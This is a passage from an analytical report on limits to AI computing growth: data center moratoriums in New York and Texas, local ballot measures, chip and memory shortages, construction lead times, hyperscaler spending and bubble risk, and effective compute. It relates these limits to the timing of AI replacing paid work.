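The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, which would impose a one-year moratorium on sites above 20 MW and set new electricity rates and labor rules (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*). The law firm Hodgson Russ thinks Hochul will probably veto it by the end of the year (*Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.*).

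The order affects a fair amount of planned capacity. As of May, developers had requested nearly 12 GW for data centers in New York, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026), though the Texas figures suggest they would have built only a fraction of it.

Maine nearly acted first. Its legislature approved an 18-month moratorium on large data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April (Casper 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*). By June, lawmakers in at least a dozen other states had proposed moratoriums.

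Texas matters more than either, because developers are building so much there. Governor Greg Abbott, who had courted the industry for years, ordered an audit on August 3 of every data center seeking to join the main state grid. Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) announced that no project could move forward until the audit was complete, and that regulators would refuse to connect any that did not comply. Developers had to disclose their financing, ownership, and use of power and water. Only 28 of 377 companies had replied to an earlier survey by regulators about power and water.

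The pause had large gaps. It did not apply to projects with their own power supply or to places outside the main grid, such as El Paso (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*). About 300 large projects faced delays, out of more than 1,800 in the queue, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Abbott also paused new permits, but state environmental regulators were reviewing them again by November 18 (Rains, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, 2026).

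### Local opposition and the November elections

Resistance in towns and counties began earlier and may affect more projects. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of US projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. For March to June 2025 alone, it counted $98 billion across eight blocked projects and nine delayed ones. Both figures appear in Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025).

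These sums make the effect look larger than it was. A project's value covers spending over many years, and a delayed project may still go ahead. Of the $98 billion, $17 billion was for one development near Atlanta, which the county had stopped with a 180-day moratorium. Opponents also had more projects to oppose because construction was booming. Still, $98 billion is not trivial compared with the leading companies' capital spending, which was more than $370 billion in all of 2025.

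In November 2026 voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), though other trackers count a few more. In the Midwest a typical measure capped a site's electricity demand at 25 MW, and some measures applied for a limited period, such as 180 days. A few went much further. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, banned data centers with 76% and 77% of the vote. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that a Kansas community passed a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

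Opposition is strong among supporters of both parties, so it is likely to last. But most of these measures apply to only one town or county, and state law often protects projects already approved.

The most important result was in Texas, where Hinojosa, a Democrat, beat Abbott after promising to halt new data center approvals until the legislature passed stricter rules. A governor can largely extend the existing pause without lawmakers, according to an environmental policy expert in Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). Ending tax breaks or giving towns a veto would require legislation, and Republicans still control the state Senate.

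How much the halt slows construction depends mainly on whether it applies to projects that already have permits. Hinojosa has said she does not think she can stop those, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. If she is right, nearly 30 GW in Texas could still go ahead, more than half of what EPRI expects all US AI data centers to need by 2030. A bill backed by a majority of the Texas Senate would set rules on cooling, water, the grid and tax breaks from September 2027. This makes stricter conditions, perhaps after several months without new approvals, seem more likely than a permanent ban.

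### Do the rules stop construction or move it?

WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reports that critics of New York's order predicted it would drive investment out of the state. The evidence so far mostly supports their prediction. Uptime Intelligence found that in the first half of 2026, the capacity of newly proposed sites above 100 MW stayed at 2025's record level, while North America's share fell from 80% to 64% and the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. If the total held steady, North American proposals fell by about a fifth and other regions made up the difference.

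This is consistent with projects moving abroad, but it doesn't prove that opposition drove them there. The figures predate the orders in New York and Texas, other governments want AI data centers of their own, and many proposed projects are never built. Moving also delays a project, because the developer has to find a new site and secure permits and power again.

The thresholds weaken the rules further, particularly for inference, the part of computing that matters most for replacing workers. Inference can be split among smaller sites. A data center just under a 25 MW cap could run more than 14,000 H100s, and a developer could build several in different places. A moratorium on building also does not restrict the use of AI. A law firm in New York can send its work to a model running in Ohio or Abu Dhabi, so the state's order does not directly protect the firm's employees.

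Tighter restrictions across many states would have a larger effect. Suppose they slowed the growth of power for AI from 2.2-fold a year to 1.5-fold, while chips' energy efficiency kept improving by 40% a year. Computing capacity would then grow about 2.1-fold a year instead of 3.1-fold. After three years of this severe slowdown, developers would have about as much capacity as they would otherwise have had after two.

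The restrictions would benefit companies that already have sites. *Data Centers on the Ballot* notes that sites with approvals and power are becoming more valuable because new competitors find it harder to build. AI companies with large sites could strengthen their position and charge higher prices, which would delay the crossover a little for their customers.

A national moratorium would be much harder to avoid, since developers would have to build abroad. *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues for the campaigning outlet More Perfect Union, reports that at least 47 of the candidates who won seats in Congress in November had campaigned for a moratorium. That is under a tenth of Congress. President Trump, who has said that communities that reject data centers will become "backwards and poor", can veto such a bill until January 2029, and overriding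 him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Developers plan to finish the five largest sites on Epoch AI's list by then.

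## Do chips and building times set a slower speed limit?

A data center with power and permits still needs chips, and in 2026 chipmakers could not keep up with orders. A chip factory takes longer to build than a data center, so a shortage can last for years even when buyers have plenty of money.

### What goes into an AI chip

An AI chip has a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging joins them with very dense wiring. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the logic dies and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the memory. All of them rely on specialized equipment, and the most complex machines come from one Dutch company, ASML. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* points out that output can grow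 only as fast as the slowest part of this supply chain.

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Phone makers use the same logic factories, so AI chip designers that need more logic dies can outbid them for existing production. Packaging and HBM have few other buyers to outbid, so making more AI chips requires new production lines.

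Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. By the end of 2025, TSMC had expanded its packaging capacity about fivefold in two years, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had become the tightest constraint. Epoch AI expected that to last through 2027, with advanced logic becoming a more serious problem as Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, move to a newer manufacturing process.

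*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that packaging and TSMC's two most advanced logic processes were in short supply by the third quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates that TSMC will double its packaging capacity again in 2027. But some equipment now takes eight months to arrive, instead of three to six, and Nvidia's current chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation.

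### The memory shortage of 2026

HBM is a stacked form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. The contract price of a standard DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 by September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. DRAM makers took in nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, although shipments rose only about 4% in the quarter.

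Manufacturers had shifted production toward HBM and server memory, leaving less for other buyers. AI agents then increased demand for ordinary DRAM because they also use conventional processors. Shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20%. AI companies were in effect taking memory that would have gone into phones and laptops, and they can do this only until there is little left to divert.

Memory's share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. The market research firm TrendForce expects memory and flash storage to take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027 (*Memory Prices Soar*, 2026). It also expects that spending to rise by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. These forecasts imply that for every $100 of capital spending in 2025, the companies would spend $105 on everything except memory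 and flash storage in 2026 and $95 in 2027. The forecast is extreme and may well prove wrong, but it illustrates why growth in spending shouldn't be treated as growth in computing power.

Memory prices are rising more slowly. TrendForce forecast an increase of 55 to 60% for the first quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026), and 10 to 15% for the fourth. Hardly anyone in the industry expects prices to fall, though. SK Hynix thinks demand will exceed supply through 2030, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). As a seller, SK Hynix has an interest in saying so, but customers have already signed long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, so they also seem to expect memory to be scarce for at least two more years.

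SK Hynix's building plans show that money can do little in the short run. The company moved up the opening of its next factory, in Yongin, by three months, to February 2027 (HotHardware's *SK Hynix Accelerates New Fab Timeline As AI Memory Demand Surges*). It also moved up the timeline for the whole Yongin complex by 12 years, as part of a plan to spend about $710 billion over the coming decades. The company warned in June that even this would not meet projected demand (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*).

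### Why larger steps take longer

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that building times would soon slow the growth of AI companies' computing power. Its argument rests on lead time, which runs from the planning of a new model to its release. The more computing power a developer wants, the more it has to build first:

| Investment in computing power | What the developer has to wait for | Estimated lead time |
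|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | A new data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| About $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

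Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. This would matter less if investors funded several increases at once. But nobody knows how much a far larger model will earn, so they are more likely to fund one increase, see whether it pays, and then decide on the next. As the increases get larger, investors wait longer to find out, and growth slows even if every investment succeeds.

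Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which it estimated had over $15 billion worth of computing power, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If each tenfold increase adds a year to the lead time, each 2.2-fold increase adds about four months, because it is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. The first 2.2-fold increase then takes 16 months instead of 12, the fifth takes nearly three years, and all five take about ten years instead of five.

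Epoch AI acknowledged that lead times might grow more slowly than this, perhaps by only four months for each tenfold increase. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, although a project of that size would normally take one to two years. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money, and investors could use better tests of a model's economic value to learn what they need to know before its release.

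So far, the leading companies have not become more cautious. OpenAI's spending on computing is now growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Higher prices account for some of this growth. The two companies also rent most of their chips, so cloud companies did much of the waiting for chips and buildings. In 2026 Anthropic rented all of the first Colossus data center, equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, from its competitor xAI. This gave Anthropic more computing power without any construction, but it did not increase the world's supply.

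### What growth has looked like so far

Growth across the whole industry is a better test of the lead-time argument, because companies cannot all rent computing capacity from one another. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. This slowdown is weak evidence for the argument, because the growth in 2023 came from a rush to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT.

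The period since then is more informative because quarterly additions, growing 2.5-fold a year, rose about tenfold between early 2024 and mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that a tenfold increase in scale should add a year to lead times, yet growth has not clearly slowed. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia ships Rubin in large numbers. The shortages and rising prices suggest that buyers would have bought more chips if they could. The supply chain therefore seems to have limited growth to about 2.5-fold a year without slowing it further so far.

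The computing capacity of the largest single site has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because developers have been concentrating more of their chips in one place. This pace may not last. On Epoch AI's mid-2026 list of known projects, Colossus 2 was due to take the record in July, with the capacity of 1.1 million H100s, and no other site was due to pass it until October 2027. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana was due to reach 3.7 million in January 2028, but the record would need to be about 6.5 million by then to keep doubling every seven months.

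Like Epoch AI's ranking of sites by power, this list probably understates future growth, and Colossus 2 has already passed the figure expected for July. Hyperion's planned lead time has also shortened, since Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the site was expected in late 2029 or 2030.

### How long training can outgrow the chip supply

Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply because each uses only about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity. Once runs stop getting longer, around 2027, their share will double every year if their compute grows fivefold a year and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold. It would rise from 2.5% to 10% in two years and to 40% in four.

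No developer has close to 40% of the world's operating AI capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of it at the end of 2025. About half of OpenAI's share went to serving users. A training run that needed 10% of world capacity would occupy most or all of OpenAI's chips.

A developer can put off this limit by acquiring a larger share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI). In a hypothetical case from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of world capacity and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. If the world total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 80% in about three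 years. Once they held that much, their training runs could grow little faster than the chip supply.

Very large runs face another limit, which more chips cannot remove. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, exchange their results and update the model before starting the next batch. With more chips a developer can use larger batches, but beyond a certain size the extra text improves the model very little. A larger run then needs more steps, and each step takes a minimum time because of latency, the delay as data travels between chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that latency would cap training runs at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP on the hardware of the time, or 6,000 to 200,000 times the size of Grok 4's training run. Even at fivefold growth a year, runs would not reach that cap until between about 2030 and 2033, and faster connections between chips would raise it. The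 chip supply is likely to slow training first.

### Too few chips to run the models

Developers also need chips for inference. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold.

To estimate supply, the researchers calculated how fast Nvidia's latest chips, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could run Kimi K2.6, a leading open model. They worked out how long the chips need to do the arithmetic and to move data in and out of memory, then adjusted the results to match 111 real test runs. The speed depends heavily on how much text the model has to read. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, as when an agent works through a large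 body of code, they could produce only 500 million.

To estimate demand, the researchers used the number of tokens that Google processes and an outside estimate for all providers, both of which had been growing about tenfold a year. As a check, they calculated how many output tokens would be needed if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as employees at Meta or Apple do. The result was between 200 million and 4 billion a second. The top of that range is more than the chips could supply for long inputs.

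The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between demand and supply. Providers cannot process more tokens than their chips can handle, so tenfold growth in tokens processed means that they met that demand, largely by using smaller and more efficient models. The supply estimate of 3.4-fold a year could also be too high or too low. Computing capacity has grown more slowly than that since 2024, but Li's later figure for running agents was 4.6-fold.

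Prices and rationing are more direct evidence of a shortage. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026, although chips normally become more cost-effective each year. Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and gave them incentives to work at other times. Epoch AI expected the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which improve quickly enough that these users may not be worse off for switching.

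A 30% price rise does little to protect a worker whose job AI can already do. In the earlier example of the analyst's report, computing made up $4 of the $40 total cost of using AI. Tripling the price of computing would raise that total to $48, still less than half the analyst's $100.

Chips limit how many people AI could replace at once. Apple reportedly lets some engineers use up to $300 worth of tokens a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, typical for coding agents, the chips in Epoch AI's estimate could supply that many output tokens a day to about 21 million people, fewer than the world's roughly 30 million software engineers. If AI could do far more work than the chips could support, companies would bid up the price of computing until only more valuable tasks were worth automating, which would delay the crossover for lower-paid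 work. But at 2.5-fold growth a year, the chips could support ten times as many people after two and a half years.

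## Can the money run out?

The supply of AI chips can keep growing 2.5-fold a year only if buyers keep paying for them, usually before knowing how much the chips will earn. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta buy most of them. Their capital spending nearly doubled in 2026 and now uses most of the cash their businesses bring in, so further growth depends increasingly on lenders and shareholders. Investors can withdraw much faster than anyone can build a power plant or a chip factory, so money is the input most likely to run short suddenly.

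### Who pays

The table's 2025 forecasts come from Reporter.gr's *Κύμα δαπανών χωρίς προηγούμενο*, its 2026 guidance from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and its lease commitments from CNA's *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech*. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Capital spending, 2025 | Capital spending, 2026 | Future payments on leases not yet begun, mid-2026 |
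|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 125 | 220 | 137 |
| Microsoft | 94 or more | 170 | 329 |
| Alphabet | 91 to 93 | 195 to 205 | 85 |
| Meta | 70 to 72 | 135 to 145 | 347 |
| Total | over 380 | 720 to 740 | 898 |

The figures for 2025 are the companies' forecasts from that autumn, and Microsoft's covers its financial year ending in June 2026. Amazon's leases include warehouses and aircraft.

For years these companies paid for data centers out of the profits of their other businesses, such as advertising and online retail, but those profits no longer cover the cost. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year ending September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year, according to Fitzgerald. In the latest quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

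The companies have turned to investors for the rest. Together with Oracle, they sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. L.A. Times' *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (2026) reports that Alphabet also set out to raise $80 billion by selling new shares.

Leasing lets a company use a data center without raising the money to build it. A signed lease generally doesn't count as a liability until the building is ready, so the companies' reported debts understate what they have promised to pay. Including Oracle's, the leases not yet begun came to $1.16 trillion, about four times the lease liabilities already on the five companies' books. Oracle's new leases mostly run for 15 to 19 years, and the company has warned that they may outlast its contracts with the customers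 whose payments are supposed to cover the rent.

Meta is putting up only 20% of the $41 billion cost of building sites in Louisiana and Texas, which it will rent once they are finished. In deals like this, outside investors supply the rest, often through private credit, loans that investment funds make directly.

By the end of October the five companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion of that was for leases and $1.9 trillion for other orders. Some of the leases run for 30 years and some of the orders are unrelated to data centers, so the total is a poor guide to spending in any one year.

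Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power. Anthropic has signed commitments worth $895 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and OpenAI has signed commitments worth about $750 billion through the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Adding these sums to the $3 trillion would count many of the same chips twice, since Amazon, Google and Oracle buy chips to rent to the laboratories. The laboratories pay with revenue and investors' money. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, the largest public offering ever, and OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September.

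### What one year's spending has to earn

The owner of a data center has to earn back its cost before the equipment becomes worthless, plus a return for lenders and shareholders. The yearly amount works like a mortgage payment:

payment = K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

K is the purchase price, r is the required return and n is the life of the asset in years.

The midpoint of the four companies' spending guidance for 2026 is $730 billion, and this estimate assumes they spend all of it on AI. Alphabet spends about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment, which it writes off over six years, and 35% on data centers, which it writes off over 7 to 40 years. The estimate applies that split to all four companies and assumes that equipment lasts six years, buildings last 20 and the required return is 10%. The equipment then costs $109 billion a year and the buildings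 $30 billion. If electricity, staff and other running costs take 30% of revenue, customers must pay about $200 billion a year to justify the 2026 spending alone.

If the equipment lasts only three years, they must pay about $315 billion. Storm argues in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* that AI chips may become obsolete within two or three years because Nvidia releases a new generation every year. But rental prices rose in early 2026, which would be odd if older chips were already losing their value rapidly. Still, a shortage can keep the value of old chips up, and they would probably be the first to lose value in a glut.

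Not all of the $730 billion is for AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion of capital spending in the third quarter. Alphabet and Meta also use AI to sell more advertising, and the extra income does not appear as AI revenue. But the $730 billion leaves out other large buyers. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of up to $828 billion for five companies.

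In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, a combined annual rate of $108 billion. That is about half of the $200 billion and a third of the $315 billion. The sum is rough because the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*.

The laboratories are not the only customers for AI computing, but they also cannot pay all their revenue to the owners of the chips. Anthropic's expenses for computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of the year, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or 57% of its revenue.

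Anthropic can nearly cover its present costs from sales, while OpenAI's investors pay for more than half of what it spends. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. (Its net loss for the nine months was about $104 billion, mostly from changes in the accounting value of notes and derivatives.) Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion.

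Revenue has been growing fast enough to close the gap for 2026. OpenAI's almost tripled in a year, and Anthropic's grew even faster. If their combined revenue tripled again, it would pass $315 billion. But by then the companies would have bought many more chips. If they spend $1 trillion in 2027, then under the same assumptions, the purchases of 2025 to 2027 would have to bring in about $575 billion a year if the chips last six years, or $910 billion if they last three.

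OpenAI's own commitments are just as demanding. If it spreads the $750 billion evenly over 2027 to 2030, it will owe nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its annualized revenue at the end of November.

### How long can spending keep doubling?

Starting from $730 billion in 2026, annual capital spending at three rates of growth would be, in trillions of dollars:

| Year | Growing by half each year | Doubling | Tripling |
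|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 2028 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| 2029 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 20 |
| 2030 | 3.7 | 12 | 59 |

The companies' own cash runs out first. Bank of America, cited by LaC News24, forecasts that the hyperscalers' capital spending could reach $1.163 trillion in 2027, leaving them with negative cash flow of about $163 billion for the year. That implies they would have about $1 trillion of cash before capital spending. Capital spending would slightly exceed that amount in 2027 if it grew by 50%, and would exceed it by nearly half a trillion dollars if it doubled.

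The bond market could cover the difference for a while. According to Storm, JPMorgan expected in late 2025 that the industry would need more than $1.4 trillion in 2030, which existing markets could not supply. Spending is well ahead of that forecast. If it grows by half each year and the companies' cash stays at $1 trillion, they will have to find about $600 billion elsewhere in 2028 and $1.5 trillion in 2029. The 2029 figure is roughly what all US companies with good credit ratings borrow in a normal year.

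National income sets the last limit. The US economy produces about $32 trillion a year. If AI spending doubled every year, by 2029 it would match everything that American businesses and households now invest, including in houses, and by 2030 it would take up about a third of the economy. If it tripled every year, it would exceed the whole US economy in 2030. Some of the money goes to sites outside the US, but that delays these dates by only a year or so.

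Tripling is therefore very unlikely even in 2027, and doubling would probably have to end by 2028. Growth of 50% a year might last until around 2030, if AI earns enough. The laboratories' spending on computing can grow faster than this only while their share of the total is rising. Anthropic now spends about $25 billion a year on computing. If that kept quadrupling every year, as it has recently, it would reach $1.6 trillion in 2029, more than twice what all four hyperscalers spent on new equipment and buildings in 2026.

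For spending to grow by half each year through 2030, AI would have to bring in about $2.7 trillion a year soon afterward, or $3.5 trillion if chips last three years. That is 25 to 32 times the current revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. American employers pay about $16 trillion a year in wages and benefits, so AI revenue would have to equal roughly a fifth of that, although it could come from customers all over the world.

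Customers will pay that much only if AI's work is worth more to them than it costs. So spending can keep growing quickly beyond about 2028 only if, by then, AI has passed the crossover for a substantial share of paid work or created a comparable amount of new work. If the crossover comes later than investors expect, they will probably fund slower growth, which would delay the crossover further.

### Is it a bubble?

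In late 2025, Storm argued that the boom is a bubble because customers will never pay enough to justify it. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's users had a paid subscription, Chinese models were far cheaper, and AI use among large American firms seemed to be falling. Tokens had become much cheaper to produce, but models were using so many more of them that inference costs were still rising.

Later evidence has weakened the point about customers. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year in September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, and its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. The warning about price competition is better supported. OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win business, and its annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion in October and November, nearly 20% below its internal target.

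Storm also objected to circular deals. Nvidia invests in OpenAI, which wants Nvidia's chips. OpenAI also rents computing power from Oracle, which buys chips from Nvidia. Deals like these can produce sales and raise share prices before any outside customer has paid for anything. They also spread losses. If OpenAI could not pay its bills, Oracle would still owe rent on the data centers.

The opposing case is that demand for tokens is outgrowing the supply, so AI companies can sell all the computing power they can get. International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Slides 3% as AI Spending Fears Grip Wall Street* reports that the value of contracts Amazon's cloud division has signed but not yet fulfilled rose from $496 billion to $578 billion in one quarter. Amazon believes the division can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. An analyst quoted in Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026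 Year-End Review* (2026) contrasts this demand with the dot-com boom, when much of the new capacity sat idle.

Full data centers do not show that the money will last, though. A company that sells a service below cost can have more demand than it can meet, and OpenAI spends more than two dollars for every dollar it takes in. Order books can also overstate future revenue. Amazon's presumably includes some of Anthropic's commitments, which Anthropic can honor only if its own sales keep growing. Paul Kedrosky, a venture investor quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *أسهم الشركات المستفيدة من طفرة مراكز البيانات تخسر 4.2 تريليون دولار*, warns that customers who fear a shortage may order the same equipment twice.

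Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence that demand for AI is real, since its customers pay nearly the full cost of serving them and developing its next models. But the accounts do not show that demand will support several companies of its size, or a trillion dollars of new data centers every year. Even if AI is as valuable as its developers hope, many of the people financing it could well lose money, because they paid too much or because competition passed the gains on to customers.

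### The market falls of late 2026

Investors' confidence fell sharply in the autumn. Alphabet's shares fell 12% in one day in late October, their worst day since the company went public in 2004, after a second quarter of negative free cash flow. The next day the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, fell about 4%, a loss of more than $1 trillion, according to the L.A. Times' *AI stock selloffs fuel fears Big Tech’s best quarters are over* (2026).

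Chip companies fared worse, with their shares falling by more than 10% in both October and November, the first such pair of months since 2008 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). The main index of chip stocks lost 12% on November 5, almost 11% on November 20 and another 6% on December 4, after the news that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. That left it about 36% below its June record (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). Chip stocks rallied strongly in between, and some of November's turbulence came from the resignation and quick return of Nvidia's chief executive.

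Lenders also became more cautious, which matters more for construction. CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. The yield on its bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. The cost of insuring against a default by Oracle or Alphabet reached a record. The US Federal Reserve had also raised interest rates for the first time since 2023, making borrowing more expensive for everyone.

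The largest companies have barely changed their plans. At the end of October their combined spending guidance for 2026 was $720 billion to $740 billion, compared with $720 billion to $745 billion in July. Microsoft had cut its figure by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late. For 2027, Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expected a significant increase, which fits the forecast in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that hyperscalers would spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

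These statements came before the worst of the November falls, and the companies will not report again until early 2027. Suppliers' orders had held up too. The generator maker Caterpillar lost 44% of its market value after June while its order backlog reached a record $78 billion.

Companies that depend on outside money have had to adjust. CoreWeave chose to borrow against its customers' contracts rather than sell ordinary bonds at current prices. OpenAI cut both the size of its latest funding round and its target valuation. Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price within days of the listing, but by December 3 they were 45% above it, so investors were still willing to back a lab with growing sales.

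### What a crash would do

Britain's railway mania of the 1840s gives some idea of what could follow. At its peak, construction took about 7% of national income, whereas the four hyperscalers' spending in 2026 is equivalent to a little over 2% of US output. Railway shares then lost about two-thirds of their value, and companies never built roughly a third of the lines that Parliament had approved. They did build some 6,000 miles of track, which carried trains for generations. Construction did not boom again until the 1860s.

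In the late 1990s, American telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed, and in 2001 only a few percent was carrying traffic. Shares in the industry lost about $2 trillion. Global Crossing, which had listed $22 billion of assets, went bankrupt, and a buyer got a majority stake for $250 million. US telecom investment fell by about half between 2000 and 2003 and was still below its peak two decades later. But the cable stayed in the ground, and cheap capacity helped streaming video and cloud computing spread.

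AI chips will not last as long as track or cable. Land, buildings and power connections may last for decades, but they account for only about a third of the spending. If companies stopped buying chips, computing capacity would eventually disappear, though more slowly than the chips' short life suggests, because growth has been so fast that most chips are new. If the capacity added each year had been growing 2.5-fold annually and every chip lasted exactly three years, the world would lose about 10% of its capacity after one year without purchases, 36% after two and all of it after three. If chips lasted six years, it would lose only 6% after three years.

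Purchases are unlikely to stop, because the largest buyers are much richer than the telecom companies were. By Bank of America's figures, the hyperscalers could spend about $1 trillion of their own cash in 2027, more than they spent in 2026, even if lenders refused to finance AI at all. The main effects of a credit crisis alone would be to stop spending from growing and to bankrupt some smaller firms. A collapse in AI revenue would be worse, because shareholders would press companies to cut back even where they could afford to continue. But each dollar would buy more computing power than it does now, because the prices of memory and other scarce components would fall.

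If lower prices left a developer short of money, it would postpone its next large training run, so work that current models cannot do would stay with people for longer. But finished models would remain usable, and firms that had bought chips cheaply from bankrupt owners could run those models profitably at prices that would have ruined the chips' original buyers. If OpenAI failed, a new owner could take over its models without most of its commitments, much as Global Crossing's buyer took over its cables, and offer the models to employers for less.

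## If the inputs grow more slowly, how much does AI progress slow?

A shortage of electricity, chips or money would slow the growth of computing power, but developers could still improve AI by finding better methods. The size of the slowdown therefore depends on how fast methods are improving and whether they would keep improving without more computing power. Researchers disagree widely about both.

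### Effective compute

Researchers often combine computing power and methods in a single measure, effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is the factor by which better methods have cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. A developer that learns to train equally good models with half the compute has doubled its effective compute without using more chips.

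Suppose training compute grows fourfold each year and methods improve threefold. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, so a 1,000-fold gain takes 2.8 years. If growth in training compute falls to 1.5-fold a year, the same gain takes 4.6 years. If training compute stops growing but methods still improve threefold a year, it takes 6.3 years, which is 3.5 years longer than in the first case.

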